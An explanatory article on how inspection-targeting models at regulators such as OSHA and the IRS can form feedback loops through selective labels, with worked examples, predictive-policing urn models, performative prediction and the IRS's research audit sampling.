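# Feedback loops when AI chooses whom a regulator inspects and learns from the results

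## What happens when a model chooses the inspections it learns from?

A feedback loop occurs in inspection when a regulator's choice of whom to inspect shapes the data it uses to make its next choice. Such loops are possible at tax agencies, city health departments and workplace safety agencies because they learn whether someone has broken a rule mainly through inspections, and can inspect very few of the people and businesses they oversee. Some of these agencies use statistical or machine-learning models to choose whom to inspect. If the findings are used to train the next model, the current model's choices determine what evidence that model learns from.

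### Why regulators have to choose

A regulator may inspect only a small share of the sites it oversees. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Together they have about 1,850 inspectors for 130 million workers at more than 8 million worksites, or roughly one inspector for every 70,000 workers, according to OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics*.

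The agency can choose where to carry out only some of these few inspections. Of the 30,273 federal inspections in fiscal year 2025, OSHA classes 16,311 as "unprogrammed", meaning that a complaint, an injury or death, a referral or something similar prompted them. A model could most directly steer the other 13,962, which came from programmes aimed at industries and operations with known hazards.

Some regulators must inspect every site. The US mine safety agency, for example, must inspect every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice, as AIHA (2026), an association of occupational hygienists, notes. This produces results for every site, so the problem hardly arises as long as the agency follows the rule. But the agency dropped the requirement for 176 mines that inspectors at first could not reach, and those mines went two to four years without inspections.

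### From record to score to visit

An agency that has to choose which cases to inspect usually starts with records on all of them. For a restaurant, these might be its age, type of food, past violations and customer complaints. A selection model uses these records to give each case a risk score, which determines or helps determine whether the case gets inspected. The agency ranks the cases by score and sends inspectors to as many as its budget allows. Each inspector records what she finds, and this result is the label, the answer the model is supposed to predict. The agency adds the newly labelled cases to its file, refits the model and starts another round.

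Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, describe this cycle in general terms. In every period the agency can see the characteristics of all cases, but it learns the quantity it cares about only by acting on a case. It needs an audit to find out how much tax someone failed to pay, for example, or a visit to find out how many food safety rules a kitchen breaks. They also point out that many agencies already run such a cycle without having written it down as an algorithm. An inspector who keeps returning to the streets where she found trouble last year, and so never learns about the others, is in a feedback loop, and a model repeats the same pattern across a whole city or country at once.

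A small invented city helps to fix the vocabulary. It has 1,000 restaurants and one inspector, who can make 100 visits a year.

| Term | Meaning | In the inspector's year |
|---|---|---|
| Selective labels | Results exist only for the cases that someone chose to inspect | She has findings for 100 restaurants and nothing for the other 900 |
| Greedy selection | Always inspecting the cases that the current model scores highest | She visits the top 100 restaurants on the list and no others |
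| Exploration | Inspecting some cases in order to learn about them, although the model does not rank them highest | She spends ten visits on delivery-only kitchens because the city has few findings about them |
| Random inspection | Inspecting a case drawn by lot with a known probability, whatever its risk score | She draws 20 names from a hat that holds all 1,000, so each restaurant has a 2% chance |
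| Hit rate | The share of inspections that find a violation | 40 of her 100 visits turn up a violation, a hit rate of 40% |
| Prevalence | The share of all cases, inspected or not, that are in violation | 180 of the 1,000 restaurants are in violation, or 18%, though nobody at city hall knows it |

Random inspection is the one form of exploration that lets the city learn something about every restaurant in the draw, including those not visited, because the inspector picks by lot at known odds. When she follows a hunch instead, the city learns only about the restaurant she visits and perhaps a few like it.

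Each exploratory visit could have gone to a likelier offender. Henderson and colleagues describe this as the standard trade-off between exploitation and exploration, in which an agency can miss a new tax shelter if it relies too heavily on what it already knows, but wastes staff time if it devotes too much effort to gathering information.

### How the hit rate can rise while the city gets worse

The hit rate is an attractive number for an agency. It comes straight out of the agency's own files and it sounds like a measure of accuracy. It does measure how well the agency chose the visits it made. What it leaves out becomes clear from a piece of arithmetic, which assumes for simplicity that a visit to a restaurant in violation always uncovers the violation:

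missed violators = (prevalence × number of cases) − (hit rate × number of inspections)

The city has three of the four numbers on the right in its files, but it can't do the calculation without the fourth, prevalence. Even a very high hit rate doesn't make up for the missing number. If an agency inspected 1% of workplaces and found a violation at every one, it would still have no results for the other 99%.

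Suppose the invented city has 400 sit-down restaurants and 600 delivery-only kitchens. In the first year, 120 of the sit-down restaurants and 60 of the delivery kitchens are in violation. The inspector visits 60 sit-down restaurants and finds 36 violators, and visits 40 delivery kitchens and finds 4. The city retrains its model on these 100 results, and the new version ranks the sit-down restaurants most likely to be in violation above every delivery kitchen. Under greedy selection, all 100 visits go to sit-down restaurants in both the second and third years. With more labels from sit-down restaurants, the model gets better at predicting which of them are in violation, so the inspector finds 55 violators in the second year and 60 in the third.

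Meanwhile, inspectors don't visit the delivery kitchens, and standards there fall. The number of delivery kitchens in violation rises from 60 in the first year to 120 in the second and 180 in the third, while the number of sit-down restaurants in violation stays at 120.

| Year | Visits | Violators found | Hit rate | Violators in the city | Prevalence | Violators missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
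| 1 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 180 | 18% | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 240 | 24% | 185 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 300 | 30% | 240 |

The last three columns show that 100 more violators escaped in the third year than in the first, but city hall can't see this from its files. It can see only the first four columns, where the model looks like a success because the hit rate has risen by half since it started.

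Retraining does not help here because the newest data on delivery kitchens is still from the first year, when inspectors found four violations in 40 visits, a rate of 10%. The true rate has since risen to 30%. Inspecting 20 of those kitchens chosen at random would find about six violators on average, enough to suggest that the rate had risen.

A visit to one of the model's chosen sit-down restaurants still finds a violation twice as often as a visit to an average delivery kitchen. But the 30% violation rate for delivery kitchens is an average over 600 of them. Some may be much worse, and with almost no labels from these kitchens, the model has little basis for predicting which. The city therefore has no way of knowing whether it is passing over better targets than the restaurants at the top of its list.

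With a fixed number of visits, a higher hit rate always means more violators caught, so in the example the number missed rises only because the kitchens deteriorate. After a budget cut, the hit rate and the number missed can both rise without any change in the kitchens. If the cut halves the inspector's visits to 50 and the number of violators stays at 180, her hit rate might rise from 40% to 60% because she now sees only the most obvious cases. She would then find 30 violators instead of 40 and miss 150 instead of 140.

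Another problem with the hit rate is that it counts a trivial violation the same as a huge one. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the example of a tax agency that audits ten people with incomes above $10 million. Nine audits find nothing and the tenth brings in $500,000. The hit rate is only 10%, so an agency that judges itself by its hit rate will pursue small, easily proven errors instead.

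More elaborate measures of accuracy have the same basic weakness if an agency computes them only from the cases it inspected. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that such figures can misrepresent a model's performance and may overstate it where accuracy matters most. Assessing the model fairly requires methods designed for missing results.

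### Three places a model's labels can come from

The danger of a feedback loop depends heavily on where a model's training labels come from. The invented city's model learns from the results of inspections it chose. Many selection models do not, although they look the same from the outside because they also turn records into scores that guide inspectors.

When a model learns from the inspections it chooses, the errors that persist tend to be underestimates of risk. If the model underrates a group of cases, inspectors stop going there, and the next version has no new results from that group to correct the error. If it overrates a group, inspectors visit often and find little, and those results lower the group's scores.

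When a model learns from random inspections, its scores do not affect which cases supply its labels. The best-known example is at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. Each year it selects about 15,000 tax returns for research audits using a stratified random sample, sorting taxpayers into groups and drawing at random within each group. The results train a scoring system, the Discriminant Function (DIF), that helps to select returns for operational audits, which the agency opens to find and collect unpaid tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, stress that the findings of operational audits do not go back into the DIF model. A low score this year therefore does not keep that kind of return out of next year's training data. DIF scores can still be wrong, because the random sample is small relative to the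 number of taxpayers, it ages, and some income is hard for any auditor to find.

The third source of labels is reports from someone other than the inspector. Employers that have to report injuries must do so even if the safety agency never visits, so a model that predicts injuries can learn from workplaces that have never been inspected. OSHA tends to give priority to workplaces with high recorded injury rates, as Johnson and colleagues describe, and a model can refine that approach. If the model wrongly rates a factory as safe and workers keep getting hurt there, the injury reports will show the error.

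Reported outcomes also have weaknesses. An employer who conceals injuries will look safe, and employers have more reason to conceal them if injury reports attract inspectors. Injury reports can also miss violations, since a machine without a guard can run for years before it injures someone. Some feedback remains even when a model learns from reported injuries, because an effective inspection reduces them. A model that later uses the lower injury count without accounting for the inspection may underestimate how dangerous the workplace was before it.

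Most agencies' inspections come from a mixture of sources. OSHA's 16,311 unprogrammed inspections in 2025 included 6,664 that followed complaints and 6,079 that followed referrals. If an agency trains a model on results like these, it gets labels from workplaces that the model might have passed over, which weakens the feedback loop. However, these workplaces are not a random sample, because they were inspected after a worker was willing to complain or another body noticed something. Frightened or badly informed workers will file few complaints however bad the conditions are. To judge how exposed an agency is to a feedback loop, one therefore has to know what share of its labels came from each source.

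### Where the name comes from

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" in research on bail, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues then worked through a large application in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial is in effect predicting what the defendant will do if released. Both teams wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict this better, but the judges' decisions had already determined which outcomes anyone could observe. The court finds out whether a defendant returns for his hearing only if the judge releases him, so there is no record of what jailed defendants would have done.

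The missing outcomes are also not a random subset. A judge sees things in the courtroom that aren't recorded in the data, such as how the defendant behaves or who has come to support him. Two defendants with identical files may therefore differ in ways that led the judge to release one and hold the other, so the released defendant's outcome is a poor guide to what the other would have done. The same problem arises when inspectors act on unrecorded information, such as a smell from the kitchen door or a neighbour's remark.

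Inspectors visit the businesses they consider suspicious, so a model trained on their results has little information about the businesses that no one thought to worry about. Bail models have the opposite gap because judges release the defendants they consider safe, which leaves little information about how the defendants they feared most would behave if released.

Liu and colleagues trace the underlying problem, which is older than its name, to work on selectively observed data that econometricians were publishing by 1979. The problem is still current, and *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as having evaluation data that come from the same decision system one hopes to improve.

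The bail studies compared an algorithm with human judges on past decisions. A regulator that retrains its model every year on the results of inspections the previous version chose has a further problem, because the results missing from each round affect the next. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a single round of retraining on the observed cases alone can leave a model as far from the right answer as its range of possible settings allows, even when the population does not change.

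## How does a selection model come to confirm its own mistakes?

Bad luck in the first few inspections can be enough to make a selection model go wrong. Suppose 20% of businesses in each of two groups, A and B, are in violation, but the agency doesn't know this. It starts with ten random inspections in each group and finds three violations in A and one in B, so it estimates the violation rate at 30% for A and 10% for B. From then on it uses greedy selection, sending all 100 of its inspections each year to the group with the higher estimate.

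In the first year the inspectors carry out 100 inspections in A and find 20 violations, the average result for a true rate of 20%. Counting the first ten inspections, the agency now has 23 violations from 110 inspections in A, or about 21%. Its estimate for B is still 10% because nobody has inspected there again.

| Year | Violations found in A so far | Estimate for A | Violations found in B so far | Estimate for B |
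|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 of 10 | 30% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 23 of 110 | 20.9% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 43 of 210 | 20.5% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 3 | 63 of 310 | 20.3% | 1 of 10 | 10% |

The agency's estimates start ten percentage points too high for A and ten too low for B. New findings from A nearly eliminate the overestimate within a year, but the underestimate lasts. A's estimate now has practically no chance of falling below 10%, so the agency never visits B again.

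A little bad luck is enough to start this. If a group's true violation rate is 20%, ten random inspections will find one violation or none about 38% of the time, giving an estimate of 10% or lower. With 50 initial inspections, the chance of an estimate that low drops to about 5%.

If the two groups have the same rate, the mistake doesn't reduce the number of violations found, since 100 inspections would find about 20 in either group. But suppose B's true rate is 30%. Ten inspections there would still find at most one violation about 15% of the time, and after such a start every figure in the table stays the same, because all the new results come from A. The agency finds 20 violations a year when the same inspections in B would have found 30, a difference of 100 over a decade. Nothing in its files looks wrong, since the model predicts a rate of about 20% in A and inspectors find about 20%.

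### Why underestimates last

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the same lopsidedness appears whenever earlier results decide where the next observations come from, provided the selection rule meets two conditions. First, a better record never makes the rule less likely to pick an option (for an inspector, a "better" record is one with more violations). Second, while the rule passes over an option, that option's exact record doesn't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the average result recorded for each option is, over many repetitions, at or below the true average. The two are equal only if the number of observations doesn't depend on what the earlier ones showed.

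In their smallest example, an agency inspects one business in each of two groups, then makes a third inspection in whichever group had the higher result, with ties going to the first group. If both groups have a true rate of 20%, their formulas give an average estimate of 18.4% for the first and 13.6% for the second. As in the larger example, a first result that is high by chance attracts another inspection, which tends to pull the average back down, while one that is low by chance often goes uncorrected. The theorem also covers some rules that include exploration, so exploration reduces the bias in raw averages but doesn't remove it.

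Whether greedy selection stays wrong permanently depends on what the agency can infer about one group from another. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this can happen for a broad class of problems. Greedy selection can get stuck permanently when there is a "decoy", a false belief that is correct about the option it favors. Suppose the true rates are 20% in A and 30% in B. The belief "20% in A, 10% in B" is then a decoy. An agency that holds it will inspect A, and no number of inspections there will contradict it because it is correct about A.

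If the agency knew that the two rates added up to 50%, there would be no decoy. Inspectors would learn that A's rate was 20%, and the agency would conclude that B's was 30% and switch to B. Slivkins and colleagues proved that greedy selection succeeds in the long run if there is no decoy. If there is one, the chance of getting stuck forever is above zero, but it may be very small.

### A second loop, from counting findings

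An agency can also create a feedback loop while still inspecting both groups, if it trains its model on the number of violations found in each group and ignores how many inspections each group received.

Suppose A and B both have a true violation rate of 20%, and that A gets 80 visits and B gets 20. Inspectors find 16 violations in A and four in B. Judged by the counts alone, A's problem looks four times as big as B's. If the agency divides next year's visits in proportion to the counts, A gets 80 visits again and the split never changes. Dividing violations by visits corrects this, since 16 out of 80 and four out of 20 are both 20%. Dividing didn't help in the earlier example because the agency had no new findings from B.

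When the true rates differ, counts exaggerate the difference. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and the agency starts with equal visits, then divides each year's visits in proportion to the previous year's counts. B's visits grow by a tenth relative to A's each year, so B gets 72% of the visits after ten years and more than 99% after 50.

### The urn model of predictive policing

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this count loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and whatever the patrols find is added to the records. The simplest version of their model has one officer, two areas and an urn, in which red balls stand for the crimes recorded in one area and black balls for those recorded in the other.

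1. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

These assumptions favour the software, because officers find crime at exactly the true rate wherever they go. Even so, when two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start, rather than reliably at one half. That level is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with three red balls and one black, like the first findings in A and B, the red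 area ends up with 75% of patrols on average and has an 87.5% chance of getting more than half.

If one area has more crime than the other, it eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of crime rates of 10% and 11%, where the share of patrols going to the second area approaches 100% with probability 1. Greedy selection may favour the wrong area, but the urn model favours the one with more crime because every draw has some chance of sending the officer to the neglected area.

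How bad this outcome is depends on the agency's aim. Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, which here means a split of about 48% to 52%. An agency that only wanted to find the most violations would be content to send everyone to the 11% area, as long as the rates never changed. But its records would still badly distort its picture of the other area, and it would be slow to notice if violations there increased.

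They also ran the urn model on figures for Oakland, California. Police records held 609 incidents for the busiest area and seven for an area picked at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so patrols in proportion to crime would have gone to the busiest area 61% of the time. In the simulations, which also let old records gradually drop out, the model moved towards sending the officer to the busiest area every day.

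**Reports from the public.** Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. In the urn model, these reports add balls for both areas every day, so neither area's share can fall to zero. But the area with more patrols also gets more balls from officers' discoveries, so it ends up with more than its fair share of patrols. If reports and discoveries count equally, the formula for the 10% and 11% areas gives the 11% area 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland areas, it gives the busier one about 66% instead of 61%. Accurate reports remove most of the distortion in these cases.

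That result assumes that people in every area report crime at the true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (2026), which uses Chicago's published crime records, also warns against treating such records as the truth.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the feedback loop by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often officers go to an area. Suppose officers make 90 visits to one area and ten to another, and both have a crime rate of 20%. They discover 18 crimes in the first and two in the second. The correction drops each record from the first area with a probability of 90% and each record from the second with a probability of 10%, which leaves an average of 1.8 records from each. Reports from the public don't depend on patrols, so the correction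 keeps them all.

Throwing away 16 of 18 records is wasteful. Keeping them all, but giving each a weight that shrinks as visits become more likely, achieves the same result. This is the Horvitz–Thompson method, which survey statisticians have used since 1952. Both methods change only the data that go into the software. Ensign and colleagues tried the filter in simulations of PredPol, a commercial program. The share of patrols varied wildly from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the correct level once it was added, though still with a lot of noise.

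Neither version of the correction would help the agency in the first example. Greedy selection gives B no chance of a visit, so the agency has no records from B to keep or reweight. The correction works only if every group has some chance of inspection.

### When inspectors know the score

Dividing by visits, or weighting by them, assumes that a visit is equally likely to uncover a violation at any site. That may not hold if inspectors can see the model's scores. Suppose they search high-scoring sites so thoroughly that they find 90% of the violations there, but give low-scoring sites a quick look and find half. If 20% of sites in both groups are in violation, the records will show 18% in one group and 10% in the other. More visits make these figures more precise without bringing them closer together. Choosing sites at random doesn't help either if the inspectors still know the scores. The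 agency would have to hide the scores or make inspectors follow the same procedure everywhere.

Inspectors' findings depend on more than the state of the premises. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, an analysis of thousands of food-safety inspections, found that inspectors cite more violations when the last establishment they visited had poor or worsening compliance, and fewer after a long day of inspecting. Individual inspectors also differ in how many violations they cite, which complicates the use of a model to schedule restaurant inspections in Chicago. These findings are not direct evidence about risk scores, but if poor compliance at one establishment can make an inspector stricter at the next, a high risk score could plausibly have the same effect.

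The closest evidence comes from policing. In 2013 Chicago's police department listed 426 people whom a model rated at the highest risk of gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put Into Practice*, compared them with similar people not on the list. Those on the list were neither more nor less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suggest this may be because some officers used the list for leads when trying to close shooting cases.

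If that is what happened, being on the list raised a person's chance of arrest without any change in their behaviour, and a model trained on those arrests would have appeared to confirm the list. The evidence is thin, however, because police arrested only nine people on the list for a shooting in the following year, and the comparison relied on statistical matching because the department had not chosen people for the list at random.

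### When the inspected react

So far the violation rates have stayed the same whatever the agency did. In practice, a business may fix violations if it expects an inspection and stop complying if it never sees an inspector. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

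With inspections, the effect is usually the opposite. Suppose that 30% of a group would be in violation if inspectors never came, and that every ten percentage points of predicted risk bring enough inspections to lower the rate by five points. A model that predicts 30% brings the rate down to 15%. The agency retrains the model, which now predicts 15%, so the agency inspects less and the rate rises to 22.5%. The next prediction is 22.5%, which brings the rate down to 18.75%. The swings shrink each time, and the prediction and the resulting rate converge on 20%.

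Perdomo and colleagues call a model at such a resting point performatively stable. Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let D(θ) stand for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from using the model. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. A model with settings θ* is then stable if:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on cases drawn from D(θ*)

The model best fits the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes it as a model whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

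Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable model. If every ten points of predicted risk lowered violations by ten points instead of five, a prediction of 30% would bring the rate down to zero. The retrained model would predict zero, inspections would stop and the rate would return to 30%. The predictions would alternate between 30% and zero forever, although a prediction of 15% would have been stable.

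Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges on a stable model if the population reacts weakly enough to small changes in the model and the loss function is smooth and curves upwards strongly enough. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. An agency that inspects everyone above a cut-off and no one below it may violate the first condition, because a tiny change in a score can move a business from certain inspection to none. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a way round this, in which the agency chooses at random among several models. A stable mixture of this kind always exists.

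A stable model need not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on a known feature and partly on the prediction itself. If both influences have a strength of 0.2 in their formula, the stable model gives heads a 75% chance when the feature favours heads, and heads comes up 75% of the time. A model that predicts 83% has a slightly lower average loss, even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time, because the higher prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. For a regulator, the most accurate model might likewise be one that makes violations more predictable without necessarily making them rarer.

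### Retraining when most results are missing

The original theory of performative prediction leaves out selective labels, because it assumes that the agency learns everyone's outcome after each round. Valdrighi and colleagues combined performative prediction with selective labels, and their proof that retraining can lead to the worst possible result uses an example with only two types of case.

Suppose that 90% of businesses are type 1, 10% are type 2, and all of them are in violation. The model has one adjustable setting, which ranges from zero to some maximum. Raising it increases the risk score of type 2 businesses and lowers the score of type 1 businesses by the same amount. The agency inspects every business with a score of at least 50%. If the agency had results for every business, the best setting would be zero, which gives both types a score of 50%. Any higher setting would improve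 predictions for type 2 but worsen them for type 1, which is far more common.

If the agency starts with the dial slightly above zero, type 1 falls below the cut-off, so inspectors visit only type 2 and find a violation every time. Turning the dial up always fits those results better, so retraining moves it to the maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model now gives type 2 a 95% chance of violation and type 1 a 5% chance, when the true figure for type 1 is 100%. The missing type 1 results are enough to send the model to the opposite extreme from the right answer, even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

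The example depends on a very crude model. If the model could score each type separately, the visits to type 2 would not have lowered the score for type 1, although the agency would still have learned nothing new about type 1. The proof shows how bad the error can get, but not how often real models come close to that.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a form of worst-case retraining as a remedy. The method uses the actual result for each business the agency has inspected. For every other business, it sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance of a violation, say 10% and 40%. It then scores each candidate model as if the true chance were at whichever limit makes that model look worse (the method uses a smoothed version of this), and picks the model with the best overall score. This penalizes a model that improves its fit to the inspected cases by making wild predictions about the others.

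The method relies on limits that contain the true violation rate. Limits of 0% and 100% always contain it but are too wide to be very useful. To narrow them, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that businesses with similar records have similar violation rates, and that the agency knows how fast the rate can change as records become less alike. If inspected cafés of one kind have a rate of 30%, and an uninspected café is similar enough that its rate can differ by at most five percentage points, its limits are 25% and 35%.

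The agency can't learn that speed of change from the inspected cases alone if it always inspects above a fixed cut-off. In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small set of cases accepted at random, so the method still needs some random inspection.

Even with correct limits, the guarantees establish only that the model stays within a certain distance of the stable model that full results would have produced, not that it settles down. In a simulation of bank lending, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, worst-case retraining came closer to that stable model than any alternative tested. Reusing data from earlier rounds did almost no better than training on the latest accepted applicants alone. Setting the assumed speed of change too high or too low by half barely affected the loss. However, the method has not been tested on a real population, and the guarantees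 don't account for errors from having a limited number of cases.

### When a loop fades by itself

Greedy selection can sometimes correct its own mistakes. Variety among the cases helps, provided the model can apply what it learns from one group to another. For example, if a model adds up separate effects for a restaurant's age, size and type, inspections of old sit-down restaurants teach it about the effect of age, which changes its scores for old delivery kitchens that no one has visited. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that, with enough variety in the data, greedy selection does almost as well as the best possible method for additive models like this.

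The form of the model matters as much as the variety. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy selection almost always fails when the agency can assume only that similar cases have similar outcomes. That assumption, which Valdrighi and colleagues also use to narrow their limits, therefore won't by itself bring inspectors back to a group they were wrong to stop inspecting.

Changes in the population can also break a loop. Suppose inspections in A reduce its violation rate to 5% after the first year. Three years later, inspectors will have found a total of 38 violations in 410 inspections there, or 9.3%. That is below B's old estimate of 10%, so the agency returns to B and discovers its mistake. An agency that used only the latest year's results would return sooner. Change in the neglected group doesn't help in the same way. The decline of the invented city's delivery kitchens, for example,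 never showed up in its inspection results.

Model errors can be useful because erratic scoring sometimes sends an inspector to a site that a more consistent model would have skipped. When Henderson and colleagues simulated tax audits, greedy selection did surprisingly well at finding unpaid tax. They suggest that model errors, changing tax returns and a randomly drawn pool of cases supplied enough unplanned exploration. An agency can't rely on such exploration, because it doesn't know each case's chance of being picked by mistake and so can't weight the results correctly. These mistakes also become rarer as the model becomes more consistent.

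Results from inspections the model did not choose are a more dependable correction, provided they reach the neglected group. Suppose that complaints lead to ten extra inspections in B in the first year, and four of them find a violation. B's estimate rises from 10% to 25%. This is too high, because complaints tend to point to the worst businesses, but it is also higher than A's estimate, so the next 100 inspections go to B and bring its estimate back towards 20%. If nobody in B complains, the estimate stays at 10%.

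## What do the US tax agency's audit models learn from?

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long separated learning about taxpayers from collecting money from them. It trains its DIF score on random research audits from the National Research Program (NRP), not on operational audits.

In the traditional NRP design, staff group returns by reported income, self-employment, claims for certain tax credits and similar characteristics before drawing a random sample. DIF, which dates from 1969, uses a statistical method called discriminant analysis to look for the combination of features that best separates returns with substantial errors from returns without them. The IRS works through the scored returns from highest to lowest.

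*Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the NRP's random audits to estimate how accurately people report income from a business they own alone. About 21.5 million taxpayers a year reported such income in 2014 and 2015. GAO estimated that 65% of them reported too little, by about $13,500 on average, while 28% reported the right amount and 7.5% reported too much, by about $3,500. An agency that audited only suspicious returns would rarely find the people who reported too much.

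The separation protects one important score, DIF, but the agency selects many audits in other ways. DIF supplied about 29% of the field audits that the IRS division for small businesses and the self-employed closed in fiscal year 2023, according to *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). The share can vary widely from year to year.

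### A smaller random sample

The round figure of 15,000 research audits a year is roughly right for the decade before 2016, but the sample has since become much smaller. GAO gives these approximate numbers:

| Tax year | Returns sampled | How the IRS chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Traditional random sample |
| 2006–2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | Traditional random sample |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only the cases needed to estimate improper payments |
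| 2017–2018 | 4,000 a year | Traditional random sample with an updated design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | 4,000 by the traditional method, 1,500 in AI Sample 1 and 2,500 in AI Sample 2 |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI Sample 1 only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 in AI Sample 1 and 2,500 in AI Sample 2 |

The IRS attributes the reduction to declining resources. It cut the 2020 sample further because of a pandemic backlog. Officials told GAO they expected the total to stay at 4,000 from then on.

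In a simple random sample, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Cutting the sample from 14,200 returns to 4,000 therefore makes the margin nearly twice as wide, and cutting it to 1,500 makes it about three times as wide. The IRS groups returns, which changes these figures somewhat, but officials agree that smaller samples make their estimates less certain.

Estimates for particular groups of taxpayers lose more precision. The NRP used to include over 2,500 returns a year from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Audits of these claims are central to the dispute over racial disparities. The redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 a year. If 30% of the sampled claims contained an error, the margin of error on that figure would widen from about ±1.8 percentage points to about ±4.

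A small sample is also more likely to miss something rare. If one return in 1,000 used a new kind of false deduction, a simple random sample of 14,200 returns would contain about 14 of them. A sample of 1,500 would contain one or two on average, and none about 22% of the time.

### How AI models pick the research audits

The AI samples in the table come from a pilot that the IRS began with tax year 2019. Staff first sort returns into the same broad groups as before. Models then score each return on its risk of noncompliance and how much tax an audit might add.

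For AI Sample 1, the IRS divides the returns into further subgroups by how much an audit might reveal about types of noncompliance that are new or that recent research audits have not encountered. It then draws at random within each subgroup, so every return has a chance of selection. This is a form of exploration, and because the IRS knows each return's odds of selection, it can correct for the differences in those odds.

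Suppose there are 10 million returns and the models classify 1 million of them as unfamiliar. The IRS audits 300 unfamiliar returns and finds errors in 150. It also audits 100 of the 9 million familiar returns and finds errors in ten. Counting all 400 audits equally gives an error rate of 40%, which is far too high because each audited unfamiliar return represents about 3,333 returns, while each audited familiar return represents 90,000. Weighting the audits accordingly gives an estimate of 500,000 unfamiliar returns with errors and 900,000 familiar ones, or 14% of all returns.

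The correction requires knowing each return's inclusion probability, the chance that the selection rule would choose it for audit. The corrected estimate is also sensitive to the results of the few audits of familiar returns. One more error among those 100 audits would have raised the overall estimate from 14% to 14.9%.

For AI Sample 2, the IRS re-sorts the returns left over from AI Sample 1 by the likelihood of a large tax change and selects from those with a higher likelihood. This matches the agency's aim of auditing more high earners and more people who probably owe a lot. It also brings something close to greedy selection into the research programme.

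AI Sample 1 preserves the essential safeguard, because a low score can reduce a return's chance of entering the research data, but not to zero. However, the safeguard now produces much less evidence, with only 1,500 research audits coming from a draw that included every return in 2021, compared with 14,200 in 2015. The models also influence the data that might expose their own mistakes. If they wrongly classify a new tax shelter as familiar, AI Sample 1 will contain few examples of it and the mistake will take longer to discover. If they classify the shelter as new, AI Sample 1 should find it sooner than a traditional sample of the same size would.

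The 2,500 returns in AI Sample 2 can add useful detail about large errors, as long as analysts know how the IRS chose the returns and weight them correctly. If analysts treated them as a random sample, taxpayers in general would look much less honest than they are. Correct weighting depends on good records, and GAO found gaps in the IRS's records. Several key documents were still drafts. The IRS had not recorded how it set the risk levels used to group returns, or how staff should split the data before running the models. In April 2024, while GAO's report was out for comment, the IRS added details of the models' variables and computer code.

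The IRS had no written plan for evaluating the new design either, although it stopped using the traditional method after tax year 2019. Officials said they would compare the three samples from that year by their no-change rates, average tax adjustments and audit outcomes. But the no-change rate is a poor test of a research sample, because an audit that finds nothing wrong with a low-scoring return is useful evidence that the score was right. The IRS picked the returns in AI Sample 2 for their likely errors, so that sample will probably have the lowest no-change rate of the three, whether or not the agency learns more from it.

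### Filling the gaps with operational audits

To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is exploring ways to combine NRP results with operational audits when it estimates the tax gap, the difference between what taxpayers owe and what they pay on time. Officials told GAO that this could reduce uncertainty and reveal new trends sooner. They expect to need operational results for some subjects that the redesigned sample has few cases of, such as a tax credit that helps people pay for health insurance.

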